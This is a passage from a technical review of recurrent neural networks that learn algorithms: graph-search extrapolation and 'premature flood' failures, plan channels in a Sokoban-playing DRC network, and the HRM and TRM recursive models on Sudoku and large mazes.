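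Scores at 64 nodes have risen steeply since then. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports an average of 97.2% for a single recurrent block that handles all thirty algorithms. It compares the block with other networks, including *FloydNet* (2026), which relates two nodes by combining their relations to a third, much as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm does. The table shows four of the thirty tasks.

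| Task | One network per task | One shared block | *FloydNet*, published | *FloydNet*, no hints | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 73.0% | 79.6% | 100% | 75.1% | 100% |
| Articulation points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Activity selection | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.3% | 93.4% | 99.0% |

(An articulation point is a node whose removal splits the graph. Activity selection means choosing as many non-overlapping time slots as possible.)

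These scores don't show that the networks follow the textbook algorithms. The shared block ran for only eight iterations on every task except depth-first search. Insertion sort needs 63 insertions for 64 elements, so the block must reach its answers in fewer steps. Depth-first search is harder to shorten because it visits one node at a time, and each visit depends on earlier ones. The block ran for one iteration per node on that task.

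### From 16 nodes to 1,600

A graph of 64 nodes is only four times as large as the training graphs. Sending messages between all pairs of nodes makes much larger tests impractical, since a graph of 1,600 nodes has over 2.5 million ordered pairs. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) therefore chose six algorithms that can run with messages sent only along the graph's own edges, and tested networks on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

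The table shows the results that *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) reports for a pointer graph network on random graphs. The first number in each cell is the share of nodes with the right answer, and the second is the share of graphs in which every node is right.

| Algorithm | 16 nodes | 160 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% / 100% | 99.6% / 66.3% | 98.5% / 0% |
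| Depth-first search | 82.0% / 19.9% | 26.9% / 0% | 23.1% / 0% |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 99.3% / 89.5% | 92.0% / 0% | 84.5% / 0% |
| Spanning tree (Prim) | 96.4% / 69.9% | 75.6% / 0% | 66.8% / 0% |
| Maximal independent set | 99.8% / 98.6% | 99.4% / 76.2% | 98.9% / 5.2% |

On the sixth task, finding the distance from a given node to the farthest one, the network solved every graph with 16 or 160 nodes and 83% of those with 1,600.

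At 1,600 nodes, 98.5% accuracy on breadth-first search means about 24 wrong nodes per graph, so no graph comes out entirely right. Accuracy also depends on the graph's shape. When Minder and colleagues trained the same kind of network without hints and tested it on graphs of 1,600 nodes, it got 98.9% of nodes right on random graphs but only 40.3% on Delaunay graphs, which are flat meshes of triangles. A search takes about 5 steps on these random graphs and about 23 on the Delaunay graphs. Adding nodes to a random graph barely increases the number of steps, so a network can score well on large random graphs without having a rule that works for many iterations.

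### Floods that arrive too early

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested depth separately. They trained networks on breadth-first search from *SALSA-CLRS*, where the hint is simply the set of nodes reached so far. Each node has a mark, which is 1 if the search has reached it, and a hidden state of 128 numbers. One iteration works as follows:

1. Each node collects its own hidden state and mark, the averages of its neighbours' hidden states and marks, and the largest of its neighbours' marks. It also reads two fixed inputs: whether it is the source, and its degree (its number of neighbours) divided by 8.
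2. A small layer turns these into a message, and a gated unit combines the message with the old hidden state.
3. If a readout of the new hidden state is high enough, the node gets a mark. Marks are permanent.

The correct rule needs only the largest mark among a node's neighbours, so the network could ignore the node's degree and carry nothing in the hidden state from one iteration to the next.

The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes each. None was more than eight steps deep, and 99% were at most five steps deep. The researchers trained 23 copies of the model from different random starts, then tested them on chains of cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all connected to one another. Each clique had 16 nodes, and two random edges joined it to the next. The longest chains had 64 cliques and were 77 steps deep on average.

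Seventeen networks solved all the long chains. The other six began correctly, then marked nodes that the search had not yet reached. On a chain of 1,024 nodes, one network was exact until iteration 16 and had marked every node by iteration 17. On the longest chains, the six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early and none too late. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. Every node eventually gets a mark, as it should, but in the wrong order. The network's answer depends on the order because each node's parent is a neighbour reached one step earlier.

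All six networks had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. But the hints could hardly have prevented a network from marking every node at iteration 16, because only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were still unreached after step five. Marking every node causes no error on a graph whose nodes have all been reached by then.

Depth alone did not cause the failures. All 23 networks solved every test maze, including mazes 403 steps deep on average. The six faulty networks were also exact on chains of 64 smaller cliques of four or eight nodes each.

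### What sets off the flood

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the hidden states to zero every four iterations and kept the marks, to find where the flood builds up. This repaired five of the six faulty networks without retraining and harmed none of the healthy ones. The sixth flooded by iteration five, so the resets came too late to help. The faulty networks' hidden states therefore contained something the algorithm does not need.

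The degree input triggered the flood. It averaged 0.62 in training, where only one node had the maximum of 1.88. Every node in the large-clique chains has an input of at least 1.88. When the researchers gave all nodes the same artificial value, higher values made the flood happen sooner. One network flooded after 48 iterations at 1.6, 16 at 1.9, 4 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.0. A high input caused flooding even on sparse graphs. A maze cell has about two neighbours, which gives an input of about 0.25, but all six networks flooded on the mazes when the researchers set the input to 1.9.

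The hidden state might still have been counting iterations, with the high input only causing the network to act on the count. To test this, the researchers held the input at a typical value of 1.0 for the first few iterations, then restored the true value. If the state were counting, it would continue to count during the delay, and the network would flood at the usual iteration. If the state drifted only under high inputs, flooding would be delayed by the full length of the hold. One network that normally flooded at iteration 16 flooded at iteration 22 after eight iterations at the typical input. This is closer to the 24 predicted by drift than to the 16 predicted by counting.

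None of the six networks qualified as counting under a rule fixed in advance, which required floods to come at least three quarters of the way from the drift prediction to the counting prediction. Three qualified as drifting, and the other three lay in between, so some may contain a weak counting component. Bansal and colleagues designed the progressive loss partly to discourage counting. The absence of networks that qualified as counting may explain why 5 of the 23 networks trained with that loss here still had floods.

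Like the faulty networks, the healthy ones learned a rule that is wrong for some inputs. As the researchers raised the input to 3.0 in six of them, five flooded, at values between 2.2 and 2.9. The healthy networks did not flood on the test chains, where the input averaged about 1.9 and never exceeded about 2.25.

### Which remedies hold up

Holding the degree input at 1.0 or training without it made all 23 networks exact on every test graph. Adding 200 chains of eight large cliques to the training set also worked. The density of the added graphs seems to matter more than their depth. Adding 2,000 chains of only four cliques also removed every flood, although none of these chains was deeper than the deepest original training graph. When 2,000 long, narrow grids were added instead, one network still failed on the deep chains, and accuracy on dense random graphs stayed low.

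Starting half of each training batch from random hidden states reduced the number of flooding networks from six to one. Cutting the gradients after every iteration reduced it to zero. With this cut, the loss at one iteration can't adjust what earlier iterations put into the hidden state. The difference between six and zero is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

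Some of these remedies failed when the researchers changed the network. The table shows how many of 23 networks failed on the deep chains.

| Network | Full gradients | Gradients cut at every iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| No degree input | 0 | 0 |
| No degree input, sums instead of averages | 15 | 10 |
| Residual update | 23 | 23 |
| Residual update, no degree input | 8 | 4 |

When a network sums the messages from a node's neighbours, the node's input grows with the number of neighbours, even if the network never receives the degree directly. Some of these networks flooded, while others stalled and marked nodes too late or never. The residual network replaces the gated unit with an update that adds the message to the hidden state and rescales the result. Holding the degree input at 1.0 repaired none of the residual networks trained with full gradients, but adding dense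 training graphs repaired at least 22 of 23. Adding dense graphs was the most reliable of the remedies tested on both the original and the residual network.

Networks from *SALSA-CLRS* can also flood, although they have no degree input and take a maximum over neighbours. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained them with the benchmark's code. Among those that fitted small graphs well, 3 of 7 graph isomorphism networks and 1 of 10 pointer graph networks flooded on the longest chains. Each of these four started flooding at nearly the same iteration on mazes as on chains, and that iteration ranged from about 18 to 94 across the networks. One flooded on 199 of 200 Delaunay graphs from the benchmark's largest test set. The researchers did not determine what these networks carry in their states, but the networks may be counting iterations, since each starts flooding at a nearly fixed one.

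### Correct answers that skip the steps

A network can also give the right answer without following the hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network to sort lists of 16 numbers. Over 1,000 training steps, its error on the final answer fell quickly, while its error on the hints hardly fell.

They then applied the final decoder to the network's state at every earlier iteration. The decoded list was sorted for 13 of 64 inputs at iteration 3, for 32 at iteration 4 and for 52 at iteration 10. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14. The network's hint predictions remained poor throughout, so it was not running insertion sort faster.

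A much faster method is possible because every element can exchange messages with every other. An element's predecessor in sorted order is the largest element smaller than it, so a node can find its predecessor in a single round by discarding larger values and taking the maximum of the rest. The experiment shows that a correct answer and training on hints, even together, are weak evidence that a network follows the intended algorithm. It doesn't show whether the network uses the faster method, and decoding a state early doesn't prove that the network treats that state as finished.

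### Making the network take the steps

The strictest approach limits what a network can carry from one iteration to the next. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova force every node and edge into one of a small, fixed set of states after each iteration. Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, instead of a blend of messages from all of them. Quantities such as edge weights are kept outside the states, but can affect which neighbour a node selects. The network can only choose simple operations for these quantities, such as keeping a number or passing it on to be added elsewhere, so it never has to learn addition.

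After training with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, these networks got every node right in every graph on all six *SALSA-CLRS* tasks, at every size up to 1,600 nodes. The same design without discrete states did no better than the ordinary networks. Because the states and messages are finite, the researchers could also list every possible transition and check it against the algorithm. Unlike test scores, this check guarantees correct execution on graphs of any size.

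But the designers have to supply much of the algorithm, through hints that specify which states the network should use and when it should change them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort, gave it the result of each comparison and trained it on lists of 16 numbers. It sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. When they removed one training signal, which indicated whether the current element had reached its place, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. This signal could be computed from the network's other inputs, but the network did not learn to compute it.

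ForgetNet, which Bohde and colleagues introduced in 2024, is less restrictive. It discards the hidden state after every iteration and continues only from its predicted hints. This suits algorithms whose next step depends only on the current one. In the comparison by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, a variant called G-ForgetNet scored 99.96% on breadth-first search at 64 nodes and 99.1% on shortest paths, but 74.3% on depth-first search. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested a similar memoryless network, and all 23 copies solved the deep chains and the large mazes. But on dense random graphs of 800 nodes, it got only 69% of nodes right on average. Removing the memory stops errors from building up in the hidden state, but a single iteration can still go wrong when a node has an unfamiliar number of neighbors.

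*Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (Georgiev et al., 2024) drops the sequence of steps and takes a fixed point of the recurrent block as the output. This suits algorithms such as Bellman–Ford, which finish when nothing changes, but it doesn't make the network follow the algorithm's steps. The fixed point also has to record more than which nodes the search can reach, because in a connected graph every node ends up marked whether the network searches correctly or marks nodes too early.

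A network trained without hints is free to find its own steps. *FloydNet* reports that such networks generally extrapolate better from 16 to 64 nodes than networks trained with hints, and Minder and colleagues found that hints did not always help. Depth-first search seems to be an exception. FloydNet scored 75.1% on it without hints, against a published score of 100%.

Discrete networks are harder to train without hints. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained them this way on breadth-first search, no network achieved a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to label nodes by distance from the source. A network with k states could label only the first k layers, and most of its correct answers were in those layers. Two node states and two edge states are enough to run breadth-first search, but too few to give each distance its own label.

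## A Sokoban network that extends and retracts plans locally

Maze and graph networks usually learn from correct answers, and some also learn from hints. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) instead trained a recurrent network on reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Other researchers later found that the network stores a plan on the grid, and worked out much of how local updates extend the plan and erase parts of it.

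### Pushes that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player must get every box onto a target square. The player pushes a box by walking into it but cannot pull it. To push a box right, the player must stand on the square to its left, and the square to its right must be free.

In the level below, the box starts on square 1 and the target is square 5. The player starts just to the left of the box. A # is a wall, and a dot is an open square.

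```
.  .  .  .  #
.  1  2  3  #
#  #  4  #  #
#  #  5  #  #
```

The solution is to push the box right once, walk through the top row to the square above 2, and push the box down twice. With the box on square 2, the player could still push it back to square 1. But a second push to the right puts it on square 3, where it is stuck for good. Walls to the right of square 3 and below it stop the box from moving right or down, and leave the player nowhere to stand to push it left or up.

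One wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, whereas a walker who takes a wrong turn in a loop-free maze can walk back. It therefore helps to plan the pushes before making any. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Three iterations per move

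Guez and colleagues call their design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory, a set of numbers for each square. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Most later work studies DRC(3,3), which stacks three of these layers, each with its own weights. The whole stack is the recurrent block, and it runs three times before every move.

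Every layer receives the current board at every iteration, which is a form of recall. The network also keeps its state from one move to the next, so it can continue developing a plan while the player walks.

Each layer reads one square in every direction, but the network is not strictly local. It also feeds the average and maximum of each channel over the whole grid back into the layers, and its final layers read the whole grid to choose a move. Guez and colleagues report that the averages and maxima help only slightly.

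The reward is 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every move. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The training is model-free, meaning the designers supply no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure. The training levels are 10×10 grids with four boxes and a wall around the edge.

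After a billion training moves, the DRC network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and a value iteration network adapted to the game solved 56%, despite having a built-in planning operation. On levels with seven boxes, the DRC network's performance dropped by 3.5%.

### Thinking before the first move

Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network could use more time. They made the player stand still at the start of a level while the network kept running, and this increased the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by about 5%.

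Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy, with 1.29 million weights, and found a similar effect. Six of these thinking steps, or 18 extra iterations, let the network solve another 4.7% of levels. The gain was slightly smaller with 16 thinking steps.

The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions, but also where pushing a box onto a target early does harm. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it got its first box onto a target about four moves too early without those steps. In many cases the network must have found a better solution while it stood still, rather than just avoiding a bad first move, because the first box usually reaches its target after more than six moves.

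The network sometimes gains time on its own by moving the player in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves, and giving the network six thinking steps removes about three quarters of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced circles with equally long waits, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. A circle therefore seems to have much the same effect as waiting. The researchers describe the circles as deliberate, but this is harder to support because they found hardly any trace in the network's state of whether it was in one.

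The network's final layers accept only 10×10 grids, so they had to be replaced to test it on larger ones. The replacement combines next-move predictions from all the squares, using only seven adjustable numbers. The modified network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. It solved one large level only after 128 thinking steps, which is 384 iterations before the first move. More thinking can also make it fail, as on another level that it solved with up to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more.

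### A direction for every square

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of the same trained network. Its state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. In 20 of them, a high value at a square means the player will push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another ten mark the player's own movements in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark the next move, eight mainly mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

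For the small level, the finished plan for the box would be "right" at square 1 and "down" at squares 2 and 4. The network doesn't need to store the order of the pushes, because a box that moves right from square 1 arrives at square 2, where the stored direction is "down".

This would fail if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles such cases with short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 ahead. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then also appears in a short-term one.

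To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from the previous move. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels erased.

### How a plan grows and retreats

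The network starts a plan at both ends. The weights that process the board place the first directions next to boxes and targets. The weights between path channels, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen the plan one square at a time.

- **Forward extension** starts from a box. If the player will push a box right from one square, the box will land on the next, so the kernel increases "right" there.
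- **Backward extension** starts from a target. If the plan includes a push to the right from some square, the box may have come from the square before it, so the kernel increases "right" on that square.
- **Turns** work in a similar way but increase a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so a plan tends to go straight for as long as it can.

Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the plan from growing past them. A negative value at the end of a path spreads back along it through the extension kernels and erases the last steps. The backward kernel carries the negative value back along a path that grew forwards from a box, and the forward kernel does this for a path that grew backwards from a target.

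The short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another at each square, so the strongest direction wins. When a negative value weakens the winner, another direction can take over.

The table shows a simplified version of this process on the small level. It leaves out growth from the target, and each round extends or erases the plan by one square. Arrows mark the winning direction, and a minus sign means a negative value for "right".

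| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Wall right of 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | | | | |
| 2 | → | → | | | |
| 3 | → | → | → | | |
| 4 | → | → | → | − | |
| 5 | → | → | − | − | |
| 6 | → | ↓ | − | − | |
| 7 | → | ↓ | − | − | ↓ |

In round 2, "right" and "down" are both possible at square 2, but "right" suppresses "down" because it continues straight. The plan reaches the wall in round 4, and the negative value then moves back to square 3. In round 6 the negative value cancels "right" at square 2, so "down" is no longer suppressed. The arrow at square 1 remains because the box keeps activating it and the new arrow at square 2 supports it. In round 7 the plan reaches square 4, and the last push from there puts the box on the target.

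In the real network, the values are graded, and the plan would also grow backward from the target. On such a small level, the two halves might meet before the plan reached the wall.

Dead-end filling also works back from blocked ends, but it only closes cells, whereas this network proposes a route, erases part of it and tries another.

### Changing the plan by hand

Taufeeque and colleagues followed one retreat on a 20×20 level. The plan grew back from the target, continued straight on at a junction, turned at one wall and ran into a second. Negative values then spread back to the junction, and the plan grew along the other branch until it met the half that had started at the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the plan did not retreat, and the network kept a plan that ran through the wall.

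They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, including competition between directions.

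Another test changed the direction stored in the path channels and checked whether the player's next move changed to match. It did in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the player channels, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Changing the channels that hold the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, but they come so late in the computation that this is little evidence about planning.

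These scores are somewhat generous, because a case counts as a success if any of the alternative moves works. In the 2024 study, a similar test that changed box directions succeeded in 77.8% of cases on this measure, but in 43.7% when the researchers averaged over the alternatives. One reason for the lower average is that the network resists pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck.

The mechanism also helps explain why the original network fails on large grids. It can solve a zigzag level of up to 15×15 squares, but on larger versions the path values fade as the plan gets longer. More iterations alone would not help, since the signal dies out before it arrives. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the state by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a version of the junction level at 40×40. Stronger weights can make the plan go round in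 a loop that the network cannot erase. (The main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix shows the network getting stuck at that value.)

Four more networks, trained from different random starts, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition between directions. The researchers did not report repeating the wall test on these networks, so the evidence for retreat comes from one network.

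### Plans found with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar description by another method. They trained a DRC(3,3) network and used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it, if any, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at that square, and it did far better than a probe that used the board directly. The predictions improved over 15 extra iterations before the first move, as expected if the network was still building its plan.

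Good predictions don't prove that the network uses the information. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to steer the network onto the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route.

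| Route changed | Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Still, the probe patterns clearly work better than random ones, and the network completes the route it was steered onto.

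Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. The probes and steering provide good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. To show that it evaluates them, Bush and colleagues rely on examples from levels they designed by hand. In one, the network first plans to push a box down a short corridor. The box would then block the corridor, so the player could not get beside it for the next push or reach another box. Within a few iterations, the network switches to a longer route. In another, the network initially plans to push two boxes to the same target, then changes its plan to push one of them elsewhere.

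Both groups describe a plan spread over the squares, with several parts growing in parallel from both boxes and targets. They differ in how fully they explain changes to the plan. The spread of negative values from a wall fits another of Bush and colleagues' examples, in which the plan changed after they added a wall across the planned route. It does not obviously explain the blocked corridor, where the obstacle is the box itself, or the two boxes sharing a target. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that the network has ways to avoid getting boxes stuck, but do not explain how these work.

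### How one plan beats another

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network holds several plans at once and for a value that decides between them, but found neither. The 2025 analysis did find two plans at once, on a level where a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first, but one was slightly stronger at the box's square and suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

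The network therefore compares plans by the strengths of directions at individual squares, which don't measure the length of a route. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two half-finished plans for the same box, with total lengths of 13 and 7 squares. When each plan needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route, because its plan arrived there with the stronger signal. When the longer plan needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter route. Bellman updates would have chosen the shorter route both times.

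In ordinary play all plans start from nothing, so a short route usually connects first and the network follows it. A flood finds shortest routes for much the same reason. The network's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which plans grow, although the penalty for every move presumably favoured this preference during training.

The network may push one box part of the way, move another and then return to the first. This saves walking, but the known mechanism doesn't explain when the network switches boxes. It also doesn't explain why moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make the network choose a different plan that is no better.

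Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path values act as a learned value function and that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The values do carry information about targets and obstacles along a route, and they determine which direction wins. This amounts to search if the competition between directions at each square counts as evaluating whole plans.

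## Small recursive models on Sudoku and large mazes

The Sokoban network mostly passes information between neighbouring squares. Two recent models repeat a small group of layers on grid puzzles, but they use attention, which lets every cell receive information directly from every other cell. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model with 27 million weights, called HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with 5 million weights for sudoku and 7 million for mazes. Both models solve many hard sudoku puzzles after training on only 1,000 of them. Researchers disagree about whether the models work towards a solution step by step or jump between guesses until one is right.

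### One pass through the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM keeps two states, each with 512 numbers per cell. The low-level state z_L changes often. The high-level state z_H changes less often, and the model reads its answer from it. Each state has its own module of four transformer layers. If x is the encoded puzzle, one pass (a "segment") works as follows:

1. The low-level module computes a new z_L from z_L + z_H + x, then does the same again.
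2. The high-level module computes a new z_H from z_H + z_L.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2 once.
4. The head reads z_H and predicts the content of every cell.

A segment therefore makes six module updates, which use 24 layers in total. The model runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the previous segment's final states, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers. Adding x at every low-level update is a form of recall. Wang and colleagues chose two speeds because ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle early, and further iterations then change little. In HRM, each change in z_H gives the low-level module a new state to settle into.

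Training computes the loss on the whole answer and updates the weights after every segment. Gradients don't flow between segments, so each segment has to improve whatever state it receives, much as with the progressive loss.

Within a segment, gradients pass only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with the fixed-point equation. For example, the one-number block a·s + x with a = 0.5 and x = 3 settles at 6. The exact derivative of this fixed point with respect to a is 12, but the shortcut gives 6 because it treats the incoming state as a constant. The argument also assumes that the state has settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM makes only four updates before using the shortcut, and that its states are still changing by then.

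A separate output determines when training moves on to another puzzle by estimating the value of stopping and the value of continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the whole grid is right and 0 otherwise, while the target for continuing is the higher of the two estimates at the next segment. Training usually moves on when the estimate for stopping is higher, although it sometimes requires more segments first. On sudoku, training uses fewer than two segments per puzzle on average, while testing always uses all 16.

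### One network for both states

TRM also has two states, but their roles are simpler: y is the current answer in encoded form, and z is working memory. The same two-layer network updates both:

1. Update z six times, each time from x + y + z.
2. Update y once, from y + z.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until they have run three times, tracking gradients only in the third round.

One set of weights can do both jobs because the input includes the puzzle x only when the network updates z. A segment has 21 updates, or 42 layers, so 16 segments have 672 layers. The halting rule is also simpler. One output estimates the probability that the current answer is entirely right, and training moves on to the next puzzle when this estimate exceeds one half.

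### Scores on hard puzzles

Wang and colleagues compiled two datasets. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. A good conventional solver takes back an average of 22 wrong guesses per test puzzle. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, all 30×30, with shortest routes of more than 110 steps.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of HRM's size, one pass | 0% | 0% |
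| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 87.4% | 0% |

The best sudoku model in the table, the version without attention, mixes the cells through a layer with a separate weight for every pair of positions. It therefore doesn't apply the same rule at every cell, and it can't run on a grid of another size.

HRM doesn't extrapolate to other sizes either. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM, trained on 9×9 sudoku, solved no 4×4 puzzles and could not run on 16×16 ones. Small recursive models have not been shown to extrapolate nearly as far as the networks trained on 9×9 mazes.

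Maze-Hard mazes can have several equally short routes. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the usual exact-match score counts a valid alternative route as wrong.

Ties also affect training. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found that TRM's code creates extra training mazes by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its marked route. The program that marked the original routes broke ties in a fixed way, and a rotated route can violate that rule. TRM scored 84.6% without the extra mazes and 11.7% with them. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the routes after each rotation, TRM's best score rose to 94.5%. The published 85.3% is close to the score without extra mazes, although Jolicoeur-Martineau describes using them. These maze scores partly measure how well a model reproduces an arbitrary choice between equally good routes.

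### Which parts matter

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed TRM one part at a time and tested each version on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Change to TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| A separate network for each state | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Attention | 74.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's gradient shortcut | 56.5% |

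The gradient shortcut reduces accuracy the most, bringing TRM almost down to HRM's level. Two modules at different levels don't seem to help, since one shared network does better than two.

Later experiments indicate that even the second state is unnecessary. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a recurrent transformer with a single state that solved slightly more sudoku puzzles than HRM. Glass and colleagues built a single-state version of TRM that reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for TRM in their own tests. In their design, each channel of the state moves towards the network's latest output at its own fixed rate, and the head reads only the slower half of the channels. Without this gradual updating, accuracy reached 99.3% in training but fell to 55.0% on test puzzles. Having the head read a slowly changing state evidently reduces overfitting,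 and a second state is only one way to provide this.

Repeating whole segments seems to matter more than the loops inside them. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis of HRM by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. Training over several segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed loop raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

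### How far one cell's change travels

Since attention places no limit on distance, any locality in these models has to come from training. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured it by adding random noise to the state of one cell v and recording the resulting change A(u, v) at every cell u. Their score is the share of the total change that falls in a neighbourhood N(v):

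L(v) = Σ A(u, v) over u in N(v) / Σ A(u, v) over all u

In a maze, the neighbourhood is every cell within one step of v along the route. In sudoku, it is the 3×3 box that contains v.

For TRM on mazes, 58% of the change in the answer state stayed in the neighbourhood, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. The share for HRM's high-level state on mazes was 37%. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed a change from one update of TRM's answer state to a later one, the share fell to 3.9%. They conclude that single updates make local changes and that repetition spreads their effects across the grid.

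However, the neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell itself, which can keep much of its own change through the shortcuts around the layers, without any exchange between neighbours. The results on sudoku suggest that this explains much of the sudoku score. HRM's high-level state kept 37% of the change within the box, against 11% expected by chance. But when Miyanishi and Morimura left out the disturbed cell, the share of the change within the box, row or column was close to chance. Both results would follow if about 30% of the change stayed in the disturbed cell and the rest spread evenly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models learned a local update rule.

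The speed of HRM's maze solutions is also evidence against a simple local rule. Rodrigues and Kang report that HRM's maze answers largely stabilize after the first segment, which has 24 layers. A flood that moved one cell per layer would need more than 110 layers to get from start to goal. If HRM traces the route at all, it must move information several cells at a time.

### False attractors

An attractor is a state that draws in nearby states as the updates repeat. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM has false attractors, which correspond to wrong answers. When they followed individual sudoku puzzles from segment to segment, the loss typically fell quickly to a fairly low level and stayed flat for many segments. It then either dropped to zero within very few segments or never reached zero.

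In one example, HRM started from many states between a false attractor and the correct one. It solved the puzzle in one or two segments from states nearer the correct attractor, but stayed trapped for many segments or the whole run from states nearer the false one. HRM is therefore not path independent on such puzzles.

To see what distinguishes a false attractor, Ren and Liu counted conflicts in the decoded grid:

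E = Σ max(0, count − 1)

E sums over every digit in every row, column and box, so a digit that appears three times in one row adds 2. A legal grid has E = 0. Between the false attractor and the correct one, E first rose slightly and then fell to zero. A process that only accepted changes that reduced conflicts would also get stuck at the false attractor. This makes HRM look like an optimizer of E, but Ren and Liu consider it premature to call it one.

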